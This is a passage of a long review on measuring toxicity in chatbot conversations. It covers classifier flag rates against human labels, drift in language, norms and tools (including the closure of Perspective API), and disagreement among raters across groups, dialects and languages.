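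Results from classifiers that read one message at a time still differ between early and later turns. Among conversations with at least twelve user turns, Zeng and colleagues found that flags for insults, threats, profanity and hate rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. In conversations with companion chatbots, *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that the chatbots' rates of harmful content matched or exceeded the users' only in later turns. Some of the increase in Zeng and colleagues' flags could be false, since most of the profanity flags are wrong and their error rate may change as a conversation goes on. Claude Haiku's errors on news comments produced a false trend in that way.

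### Reading a published rate

A published toxicity rate for a chatbot is therefore best read as a flag rate for a particular tool, threshold and unit of counting. On ShareChat, 1.6% of assistant messages were flagged as toxic and 5.8% of conversations contained a flagged reply, so an author could report either figure as the toxicity rate.

Comparing chatbots with the same tool removes some of these differences, but the chatbots still have different users. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with user harassment ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Repetition can also distort comparisons. Of the messages that the word patterns flagged, 37% were exact copies of earlier ones. If one person sends the same flagged prompt to a model 200 times, that model's users look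 more hostile as a group.

A random sample with human labels would resolve much of this. ToxicChat is the closest existing example for user turns. The scores Lin and colleagues report for OpenAI's service imply that it flagged about 1% of ToxicChat's prompts, a seventh of the share that people found toxic.

Checking only the tool's flags would have missed this problem, because most of them were correct. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found the same problem on a social network. People agreed with 84% of the sampled flags, but when they labelled 1,000 random posts, they found the service had caught only 22% of the harmful ones. If both figures are typical, the network has nearly four times as much harmful content as the service flags.

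Assistant turns lack even an imperfect equivalent of ToxicChat's labels for user messages. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) points out that ToxicChat does not label replies. That paper uses 1,250 human-labelled conversations, but each has only one exchange. Yan and colleagues had people check their labels for topics and for whether users got what they asked for, but do not report a similar check of their toxicity labels.

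Labelling 2,000 randomly chosen ShareChat replies would be a good start. If about 2.4% were harmful, the sample would give the true rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, enough to tell Detoxify's 1.6% from the 3.2% reported by OpenAI's service. But it would contain only about 48 harmful replies, so each tool's recall would remain uncertain by about 14 percentage points. Labelling extra flagged replies and weighting them correctly, as described earlier for rare harms, would help estimate precision but would help much less with recall.

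The raters would need to see the whole conversation up to each reply and record the kind of harm, not just whether the reply was harmful. If they also labelled 2,000 user turns this way, researchers could compare each tool's errors on user turns and chatbot replies and find out whether calibration explains the disagreement in ShareChat.

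## How harm labels and the tools that apply them change over time

Human labels for ShareChat's replies would record what raters considered harmful in the year they did the work, and a classifier trained on those labels would keep applying that year's judgements. Researchers call the resulting problems "drift", but the word covers three changes that need different repairs. First, words gain and lose meanings. Second, norms change, so people judge a sentence differently even though its words mean the same as before. Third, companies update their classifiers, which can change a text's score even when the language and the norms stay the same.

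### Words and norms

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for English words that have become insults without losing their innocent meaning, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words. They kept only words that have both a neutral and an offensive sense and occur in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 as well as in online posts from 2001 to 2024. After further filtering, 19 words remained.

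English probably has many more words like these, because the filters removed very common and very rare ones. Editors also kept most abuse out of newspapers, so the method is better at finding neutral words that became insults than insults that became neutral. Even a few such words cause errors, because a classifier trained before the change misses the insult, and a word list updated after it flags neutral uses, such as those in weather reports.

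Changes in norms are harder to notice because the text itself stays the same. Broadcasting regulators track them with surveys. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021) reported that British viewers and listeners had generally become more relaxed about most swearing but more concerned about discriminatory language. If one toxicity score covers both, a single threshold can't follow these changes, because swearing now needs a higher threshold and discriminatory language a lower one.

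Changes in norms can also reverse. *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting*, a survey by New Zealand's broadcasting regulator, the BSA, found that tolerance for strong language fell between 2021 and late 2025 after a long rise. These surveys cover television and radio, and people may hold a chatbot to a different standard.

### Modern classifiers on old text

Words, norms, spelling and printing all change over a century or more. Arnett and colleagues took a RoBERTa toxicity classifier trained on modern web text, ran it on their collection of old books and newspapers, and published some of the highest-scoring passages.

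A list of dietary laws from the Bible scored 0.99. A French text about church bells, which quotes inscriptions from 1740 and 1753, scored 0.97. Another high-scoring passage combines advice on managing railway workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the census. It contains the words "fear", "hate" and "army", but nothing hostile. A newspaper report of a man who attacked his mother with a razor also scored 0.99, although it describes violence without promoting it.

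Arnett and colleagues suggest that archaic language, capital letters, scanning errors and words associated with violence raise the score. Their examples can't separate these causes. The bell text is in French, mostly in capitals and full of misread characters, and any of the three could explain its score. The Bible passage forbids cooking "a kid in his mother's milk", and a classifier that had mostly seen "kid" used for a child might give the passage a high score regardless of its grammar. Scoring the bell text again in lower case would be an easy way to test the effect of the capitals.

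The examples also don't provide an error rate, because Arnett and colleagues chose them from the top of the ranking, where any classifier's false alarms are concentrated. The failures were bad enough for them to build Celadon, but we can't tell from this test whether the older classifier wrongly flagged one old page in ten or one in a thousand.

They also cite Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, as evidence that toxicity classifiers do poorly on historical text, and worse when the text contains scanning errors. But that paper uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is used, to study word associations in Caribbean newspapers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and it doesn't test a toxicity classifier.

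The paper contains indirect evidence about scanning errors. Borenstein and colleagues listed 110 common misspellings and checked whether the correct word was among the five nearest neighbours of each misspelling's embedding. It was 64% of the time when they split the text into whole words, but only 37% of the time when they kept the other settings the same and split it into fragments, as most modern language models do. A classifier that can't connect a misread word to the real one could miss a slur or react to a harmless string of letters. But these were small models trained on the newspapers, so the percentages don't apply to RoBERTa.

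### The period's standard or today's

Suppose an American newspaper of 1850 advertises an enslaved woman for sale and praises her health and agreeable temper. The paper's usual readers would consider this ordinary business, but by today's standard it treats a person as goods. The advertisement's language is positive and contains no rude words. Borenstein and colleagues found that the newspapers they studied used more positive words for non-white women than for any other group, and they suspect that advertisements like this are the reason.

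If annotators label the advertisement harmless, a classifier learns that offering a person for sale is acceptable when the wording is pleasant. It might then give a low harm score to a request that a chatbot write such an offer. If they label it harmful, the classifier may learn that old-fashioned advertisements are harmful, and flag a message from a pupil who pastes one into a chat to ask what it shows about slavery.

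The period's standard of harm is also hard to define. Borenstein and colleagues note that Europeans wrote most of the Caribbean newspapers and that few people other than wealthy white men could afford to advertise in them. The woman for sale would have judged the advertisement differently, but the archive doesn't record her opinion.

Arnett and colleagues mostly applied today's standard, with one unusual rule. Their annotators ignored slurs so that the labels would reflect a passage's bias rather than particular words. For example, they gave the highest score for racial bias to a nineteenth-century report on a Black candidate for Congress because it describes efforts to keep him out of his seat. The newspaper's slur for Black people did not affect the score. The rule makes sense for old newspapers, where slurs are common. But in a chat, a slur may be the only sign of hostility, and a classifier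 trained on these labels could give it too little weight.

Developers who use an annotator model may apply today's standard of harm without choosing to. Franzese and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive. They cite earlier research for this and don't measure it themselves, but to avoid it they gave the model a word's dictionary definitions without the word or any dates.

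Today's standard is the better choice for a chat classifier because the people chatting are alive now. The labels should also record whether a text promotes a harm or only reports it, as HarmFormer's do, so that the pupil's question and a request for a new advertisement get different answers. Historians who want to know which writers were unusually hostile for their time need separate labels.

Audiences have faced a similar choice with old television programmes. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that some participants in Ofcom's research worried about "sanitising history", and that participants wanted warnings to say clearly what might offend. Arnett and colleagues' content warnings take a similar approach. A filter that can only allow or block a message cannot show it with a warning.

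### How quickly accuracy falls

The evidence that classifiers decay over a few years is weaker than it first appears. Franzese and colleagues cite work by Florio and colleagues in which hate-speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their F1 on text from outside the training period. More recently, *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts, and most of the other models showed a similar pattern. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words, such as "gammon" for ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

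But the share of hateful posts also changed, from about half of the 2017 posts to about 30% of the 2022 posts, judging by the scores of a few models that labelled almost everything harmless. Together, these shares and the published F1 scores give each model's approximate recall and false-positive rate.

| Model | Year | F1, hateful posts | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
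| GPT-4o | 2017 | 0.76 | 80 | 30 |
| | 2022 | 0.60 | 81 | 36 |
| mT0-large | 2017 | 0.50 | 48 | 43 |
| | 2022 | 0.38 | 48 | 44 |
| Perspective | 2017 | 0.49 | 35 | 7 |
| | 2022 | 0.44 | 34 | 8 |

None of the three models became noticeably worse at finding hateful posts. GPT-4o flagged slightly more harmless posts, but its F1 would have fallen to about 0.64 even if its false-positive rate had stayed at 30%. The change in base rate therefore explains most of its decline in F1. It explains nearly all of the decline for mT0-large, the model that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the trend. The scores for 2017 appear to come from only about 120 posts, so a real change of several points could have gone unnoticed.

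The test also can't show how a classifier ages, because GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023 and the model may well have learned the newer meanings. *ParsHate* (2026) tested the reverse case, applying models trained on recent posts to older ones, with Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. These models did worse on earlier years, and training on all the years together gave steadier results. An archive that covers several years therefore needs labels from all of them.

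Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested new vocabulary directly by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The replacement changed GPT-4o's label on 9.4% of the sentences and Perspective's on 2.9%. Perspective also had the best F1 in this test, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, at 0.71 against GPT-4o's 0.66. Its labels changed less often partly because it seldom flags anything, and a sentence left unflagged in both versions counts as unchanged.

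Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how fast a toxicity classifier loses accuracy on chatbot conversations. The closest study is *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which tracks ten months of attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. Its detector kept up with changes in these attempts by retraining on its own labels after one month of human labels. The attempts change because people are trying to defeat the filter, so they probably change faster than ordinary rudeness.

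### A targeted update, step by step

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect drift and repair a classifier without retraining it from scratch. They tested the method on two kinds of change. For the first, they trained a small version of RoBERTa on earlier Civil Comments posts and applied it to posts from 2017. For the second, they trained it on 12,000 Jigsaw comments and applied it to DynaHate, a set of hate-speech examples that people wrote to be hard for classifiers.

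The method compares a batch of new texts with a reference batch from the source data, using five kinds of measurement:

- the difference in how often short sequences of characters appear
- the change in attacks on people's identity, where the dataset has labels for them
- the change in the classifier's uncertainty
- the change in its average toxicity score and in the share of texts it flags
- the change in the share of all texts that are toxic but missed

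Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that a text is toxic. H is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 when p is 0.9.

If any measurement passes its limit, the method selects 800 recent labelled texts for extra training. Of these, 280 are toxic texts with low scores, 200 are attacks on identity that the classifier is likely to miss, 200 are harmless texts with high scores, and 120 are the texts with the highest entropy. DynaHate has no suitable identity labels, so the method replaces the identity attacks with other high-ranking examples. The researchers then train the classifier on these texts once, adjusting only a small set of added weights and the final layer. They choose a new threshold on separate recent texts, aiming for a recall of at least 0.85.

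The false-positive rates in the table below follow from the other published figures.

| Test | Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later Civil Comments | Original | 0.845 | 22 | 0.815 |
| | Updated | 0.878 | 21 | 0.833 |
| DynaHate | Original | 0.711 | 63 | 0.557 |
| | Updated | 0.852 | 71 | 0.601 |

On Civil Comments, the updated classifier caught more toxic comments without flagging more harmless ones, a modest improvement. The original classifier had not become much worse, as the share of comments that were toxic but missed was only 1.2 percentage points higher in the 2017 posts than in the reference batch.

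The larger gain on DynaHate is less impressive. Recall rose by 14 points, but the updated classifier flagged 71% of the harmless texts. About 55% of the test texts are toxic, so flagging every text would give an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.557 for the original classifier and 0.601 for the updated one. F1 averaged over both classes hardly changed (0.533 before and 0.534 after).

Part of the gain in recall probably comes from the change in threshold. Xin and colleagues set the original classifier's threshold on Jigsaw comments and the updated classifier's on DynaHate texts. The updated classifier's recall of 0.852 is almost exactly the target of 0.85. They do not report results for the original classifier with its threshold reset on the same DynaHate texts, which would separate the effect of the training from that of the new threshold.

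The results also don't establish that choosing hard examples works better than choosing random ones. Xin and colleagues report higher recall with hard examples, 0.852 against 0.817 on DynaHate. But their figures for hard examples imply that 55% of the DynaHate test texts were toxic, while those for random examples imply 43%. On Civil Comments, the percentages are 50% and 33%. Either the test sets differed or some of the published numbers are wrong.

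The most useful result is that a monitor that measured only the overall text would have missed a rise in identity attacks in the later Civil Comments posts. Their share rose by more than three percentage points while the overall text barely changed. The overall measure also stayed below its limit of 0.30 on DynaHate, but it reached 0.28, so a slightly lower limit would have caught that shift.

An operator moving a comment classifier to chats this way would need more than 800 labels. In the DynaHate test, Xin and colleagues used a pool of 3,000 labelled texts, half for choosing training examples and half for setting the threshold. The monitor for missed harm also needs human labels, which arrive late or not at all in live use.

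### When the service itself changes

Perspective's scores for the same texts changed without anyone requesting an update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. The dataset splits each sentence into an opening, called a prompt, and a continuation. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 when Perspective first scored them, in or before September 2020, to 11,676 in 2023. This is a 46% drop, although the paper gives it as 49%. The number of complete sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from about 25,000 to 5,228.

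The texts were identical, so new words or topics can't explain the fall. Jigsaw may have corrected false alarms, or the new version may have missed more real toxicity. The comparison doesn't show which version better matched people's judgments.

Changes to Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, affected published rankings. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, scored each model's output with Perspective when it added the model, so models added at different times could be scored by different versions of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Jigsaw had an announcement group for updates but said that it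 couldn't notify users of every one.

Old scores still affect tests of newer tools. Harsh and colleagues used Perspective's scores to label their web texts. If they took the scores published with RealToxicityPrompts, some of the texts the guard models missed may be ones that a later version of Perspective would also not have flagged. The 2023 version would have had a recall of only about 53% when judged by the 2020 labels for prompts.

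A classifier can also break when a company updates a model it depends on. Some classifiers take another model's embeddings as input, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that very small updates to that model can silently break toxicity detection. It recommends retraining the classifier after every such update and not relying on its confidence to reveal a failure. Hu and colleagues' detector, which uses the probabilities a chatbot assigns to its first word, presumably has the same weakness.

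### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's reasons are that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its mission has changed. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 are critiques. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check the scores in these papers or score new texts in the same way.

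The closure may also leave Perspective's known biases unexplained. Researchers have shown that it flags African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people too often, but Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data or exactly how. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the models, the instructions for annotators and the remaining score data, or to hand the project to another group.

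Outside researchers have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including ToxicChat. The scores date from May to August 2026, and others can use them to compare a new classifier with the last version of Perspective on the same texts. The researchers recommend using the archive only for historical comparison. A classifier trained to reproduce the scores would also reproduce Perspective's errors.

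The loss of Perspective matters less for chatbot conversations. Hartmann and colleagues note that it processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its public documentation. That is roughly a tenth of an average assistant reply in ShareChat. Perspective also didn't consider earlier messages.

A large language model, which can read a whole conversation and follow a written definition of harm, is the obvious replacement. In *Optimus* (2025), classifiers built from LLaMA-2-Chat averaged an F1 of 90.3%, compared with 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, used a language model because Perspective's score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

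Replacing Perspective with language models doesn't remove its problems. *Optimus* warns that its own classifiers will probably get worse as toxic language evolves. The immigration study found that GPT-4.1-nano did better than the open model Gemma 3, but used Gemma because OpenAI's service cost nearly ten times as much, so a comparison that favours the best language model may not apply to the one researchers can afford. Replacement labellers also have their own biases. Claude Haiku, for example, tends to flag comments that say "you".

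A hosted model can also change or disappear, as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Guard models with public weights avoid this, but a new prompt can change the labels they give, and researchers don't record prompt versions any more carefully than model versions. Detoxify is also open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covered 18.

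These are good arguments against depending on a hosted service, but weaker ones against language models in general. A researcher can save an open model's weights and publish the exact prompt, which Perspective's users could never do. A fixed model gives comparable scores over time but still doesn't learn new words, so an operator who wants to catch current abuse and also follow trends needs one classifier that it updates and another that it leaves unchanged.

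Tracking these changes also requires a fixed set of labelled chats. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks, a control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the scores for the same texts change, the tool has changed. New raters can also relabel the same chats every year or two. If their labels differ from the old ones, norms or the meanings of words have probably changed. This check works only if the new raters resemble the old ones, because a different group of people may disagree with the old labels even when norms have stayed the same. To see whether recall has fallen on current language, people can label a fresh random sample of chats and compare their labels with the unchanged classifier's scores.

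## Surveys of raters from different groups and cultures

A gold label is usually a majority vote among a few raters, so it reflects the views of whoever took part. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters.

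Most datasets have only three to five raters per text. Five people drawn at random from the Black raters would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 85% of the time, compared with only about a quarter of the time for five drawn from the white raters. A classifier trained on the majority label gets no information about how close the vote was or who voted. If its developers then apply it to chats, its outputs will still reflect the views of the people who rated the comments it was trained on.

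### A large survey about comments

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers selected the comments using Perspective's toxicity scores, and took more from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most.

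All five raters chose the same point on the scale for only 15% of the comments. Nearly all of these were comments that everyone rated "not at all toxic", since such comments made up just under 15% of the total according to the other published figures. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is difficult, and the selection of disputed comments made it less likely, so people probably agree more often about ordinary comments.

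The table shows how some traits changed the odds that a person would call a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
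| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If someone would otherwise flag 20% of comments, multiplying the odds by 1.84 raises the rate to about 32%, and multiplying them by 1.13 raises it to 22%. Men and women did not differ significantly.

Religious and LGBTQ+ participants both flagged comments more often than others did. The model estimates only how often people flag, not which comments they flag, so the two groups may have flagged different ones. A majority vote can hide such differences. About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+, so they would form the majority of a random panel of five only about 3% of the time.

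### Tuning a classifier to a person or a group

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether setting a separate threshold on Perspective's scores for each person would better match participants' answers about whether they wanted to see each comment. The best single threshold for everyone, judged by F1, matched 37% of the answers. With a separate threshold for each person, average accuracy rose to 68%, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement. Setting thresholds by group helped much less. Age gave the best result, at 44%, while race gave 36%, slightly worse than the single threshold.

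The gain from personal tuning looks large mainly because the single threshold performed so poorly. The 37% and the precision of 35% together imply that it hid nearly every comment, although participants wanted to hide only about a third. A program that hid nothing would have been correct about two thirds of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds.

Kumar and colleagues also mention no separate ratings for testing, so they seem to have chosen and scored each person's threshold on the same few answers. A threshold chosen this way fits those answers partly by luck. For 22% of participants, the best threshold hid everything. The experiment is good evidence that one threshold suits few people, but weak evidence that a personal threshold would work on comments the person hasn't rated.

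### Raters who judged chats

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is the closest equivalent for chats. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A pool of 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 of the conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. For the other 350, the researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, each of whom judged every conversation. The researchers later dropped 19 of these raters for careless work.

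Raters read each of the 350 conversations and answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and policy breaches such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" makes the rating unsafe, and 33% of the ratings were unsafe. This rule is sensitive to stray answers, because a rater who answered "yes" at random to 2.5% of the questions would also rate a third of the conversations unsafe.

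Homan and colleagues estimated how raters' traits affected their safety judgments across all 1,340 conversations. Ethnicity alone made no clear difference, and the effect of gender alone was uncertain, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white men or white women.

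Some groups also reacted more strongly to severe harm. The chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme, compared with a rise of 11 points for white raters. But the study had just ten Indigenous raters, so a few individuals could account for much of this difference.

Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In one passage, each step to an older generation goes with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure and the discussion, younger raters flag more often.

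The models have no term for country, even though many of the raters lived in India. The closest substitute is a comparison between rounds of data collection. South Asian raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe seems to have risen from 11% in the first round to 63% in the third, while white raters' chance rose from 7% to 13%. The third round had more harmful conversations and only American raters, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of content and country.

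The crowd's majority label differs most clearly from the labels given by experts. Trust and safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in the other 4% it was the reverse. The researchers had aimed for a sample with about half of the conversations labelled unsafe. If the experts did label half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority missed about 60% of those. A classifier trained on the crowd's labels for these conversations would therefore apply a very different standard from one trained on the experts' labels.

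### Do people disagree more about comments or about chats?

We can't settle this by comparing the survey by Kumar and colleagues with DICES, because the two used different questions, numbers of raters and ways of choosing texts. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) come closer in *GRASP*, which calculates the same statistics for DICES and for D3, a set of 4,554 Jigsaw comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. When they grouped raters by a single trait, Krippendorff's alpha within the groups ran from about 0.15 to 0.22 for the DICES chats and mostly from 0.09 to 0.14 for the D3 comments.

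People therefore agreed slightly more about these chats, but the study designs don't allow a conclusion about chats in general. The DICES raters in this comparison all lived in the United States. Among D3's North American raters alone, alpha was 0.14, close to the lower values for the chats. The D3 researchers also picked half of their comments because earlier raters disagreed about them, and most of the rest because they mention gender, religion or sexual orientation. The Wikipedia comments in *Ex Machina* had an alpha of 0.45, so agreement differs far more between the two sets of comments than between D3 and DICES. A fair test would ask the same raters the same question about a random sample of comments and a random sample of chats.

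Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that membership makes no difference. On the chats, white men scored 1.26 (0.218 / 0.173), which the researchers attribute to a strong tendency to answer "safe". No other group's value differed significantly from 1 after a correction for testing many groups. Asian women scored 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. On the comments, six of the eight world regions scored significantly above 1 before that correction.

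Agreement was low even within these groups, so a rater's ethnicity or region is a poor predictor of how that person will judge a particular text. This is consistent with the small gains that Kumar and colleagues got from tuning to groups.

### Dialect

Dialect bias can enter through the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence on African American English. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. Raters who learned a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the raters. A later study by Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

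Nobody appears to have published the rate at which harm classifiers wrongly flag African American English in chatbot prompts. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses real interviews with speakers, but tests whether models recognise features of the dialect and how they continue a conversation.

The measurement closest to chat is in *Not Safe for All* (2026), which tests filters on prompts for image generators. One text filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. A control experiment with typing errors suggests that the dialect caused the gap, not just unfamiliar spelling. But the gaps for Indian English were near zero, and another filter slightly under-detected toxic prompts in dialect. The effect evidently depends on the filter and the dialect, so the factor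 of two from Twitter is a poor guide to its size in chat.

Switching from a comment classifier to a guard model may not remove the bias, because guard models are built from general language models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that corpus filters disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were 4% less accurate on text in the dialect.

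### Not understanding a text and not sharing its readers' norms

A classifier can fail in another language because it misinterprets the text or because it applies a standard that local people reject. More training data in the language may fix the first problem, but to fix the second, someone has to decide whose standard to use.

A test by Sabadin and colleagues helps separate the two. They ran five open systems on short test sentences that native speakers had written or checked, in eleven languages. Some sentences express hatred without slurs or insults. Others are harmless but look hateful, for example because they quote a hateful remark to reject it. The table shows how well two guard models rank the hateful sentences above the harmless ones (AUC), next to the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a rater's accuracy on hateful sentences and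 on harmless ones. Chance is 0.5 for both AUC and balanced accuracy.

| Language | Native speakers | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Hateful sentences Qwen3Guard missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 9 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 16 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 12 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 63 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 77 |

The Hindi result reflects the model's poor comprehension of Hindi. Native speakers mostly agree with the gold labels, but Qwen3Guard flags 23% of the hateful sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguishes them. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version left the AUC in Hindi at 0.54, while the average AUC over the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

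The French gold labels are in doubt because individual native speakers rated 55% of the sentences labeled harmless as hateful. Both guard models match the gold labels better than French speakers do, but that doesn't mean the models judge French sentences better.

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that ten languages with 100 sentences each and a true error rate of 10% would show a gap of about nine points between best and worst by chance alone. The gap in Qwen3Guard's miss rate is nearly 70 points. The test sentences are not requests to an assistant, which limits what the results show about chat. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds online safety systems.

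*ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger French test, with 53,622 comments from a video game forum. On a balanced sample, two French annotators agreed about 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was 87% accurate on the benchmark and GPT-4o 84%, so understanding French is probably no longer the main obstacle for models like these. Much of the remaining error may come from disagreement about what is toxic. The annotators wondered, for instance, whether a political view on immigration was toxic or merely one they rejected.

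Those scores come from a test in which half of the comments are toxic. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the full collection. The researchers accepted its "non-toxic" labels and checked the remaining 10% or so by hand, and about half of the comments they checked were toxic. So in the forum's natural mix, about half of the comments that GPT-4o-mini flagged with some confidence were false alarms.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore. It has 1,341 examples in Singlish, the local form of English, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Many began as forum comments that the researchers rewrote as instructions to a chatbot. They tested 13 moderation systems and report that performance dropped significantly.

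The size of that drop is hard to interpret. The researchers found some of the examples by looking for texts that fooled existing systems, including Amazon and Microsoft services that they later tested. About 77% of the examples are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 87%. Three language models supplied the labels, after a check against six people on only 50 examples.

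Each translation in RabakBench keeps the label of its Singlish original. If a system flags an insult in Singlish but misses it in a good Tamil translation, it has probably failed to interpret the Tamil correctly. But the shared labels can't show whether Tamil speakers would judge the insult differently. Finding that out would require Tamil speakers to label the Tamil text themselves. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) also pairs English with seven Southeast Asian languages, and *AfriGuard* (2026) pairs it with ten African languages.

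Human raters can also fail to understand a text, and asking them whether they understood it isn't a reliable check. In *D3CODE*, the paper describing the D3 comments, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) let raters answer "I do not understand this message". Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this for about 6% of the comments, and raters in China's cultural region and sub-Saharan Africa for about 2%. All the comments were in English, so the higher rate may be because native speakers notice more often when they are missing something. Davani and colleagues removed these answers, but some of the remaining regional disagreement could still come from misunderstanding.

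### One policy, a spread of labels or local settings

An operator could apply one written policy to everyone, so that two people who send the same message get the same treatment. Davani and colleagues found large regional differences, but warn that a group's tendency to find more content offensive doesn't mean that moderation policies should differ for that group. But a single policy imposes its writers' norms on everybody else. Its defenders can reply that a majority vote also imposes some people's norms on others, and that a published policy is more open because users can read it and object to it. Mitchell Gordon, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), argues that every decision will make some people unhappy, so designers should consider who those people will be.

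Another approach keeps every rater's answer and trains the classifier to predict how raters' opinions divide. Gordon and colleagues found that toxicity models that score an AUC of 0.95 on standard tests, which use a single label per item, score at most 0.73 when the test accounts for disagreement among raters.

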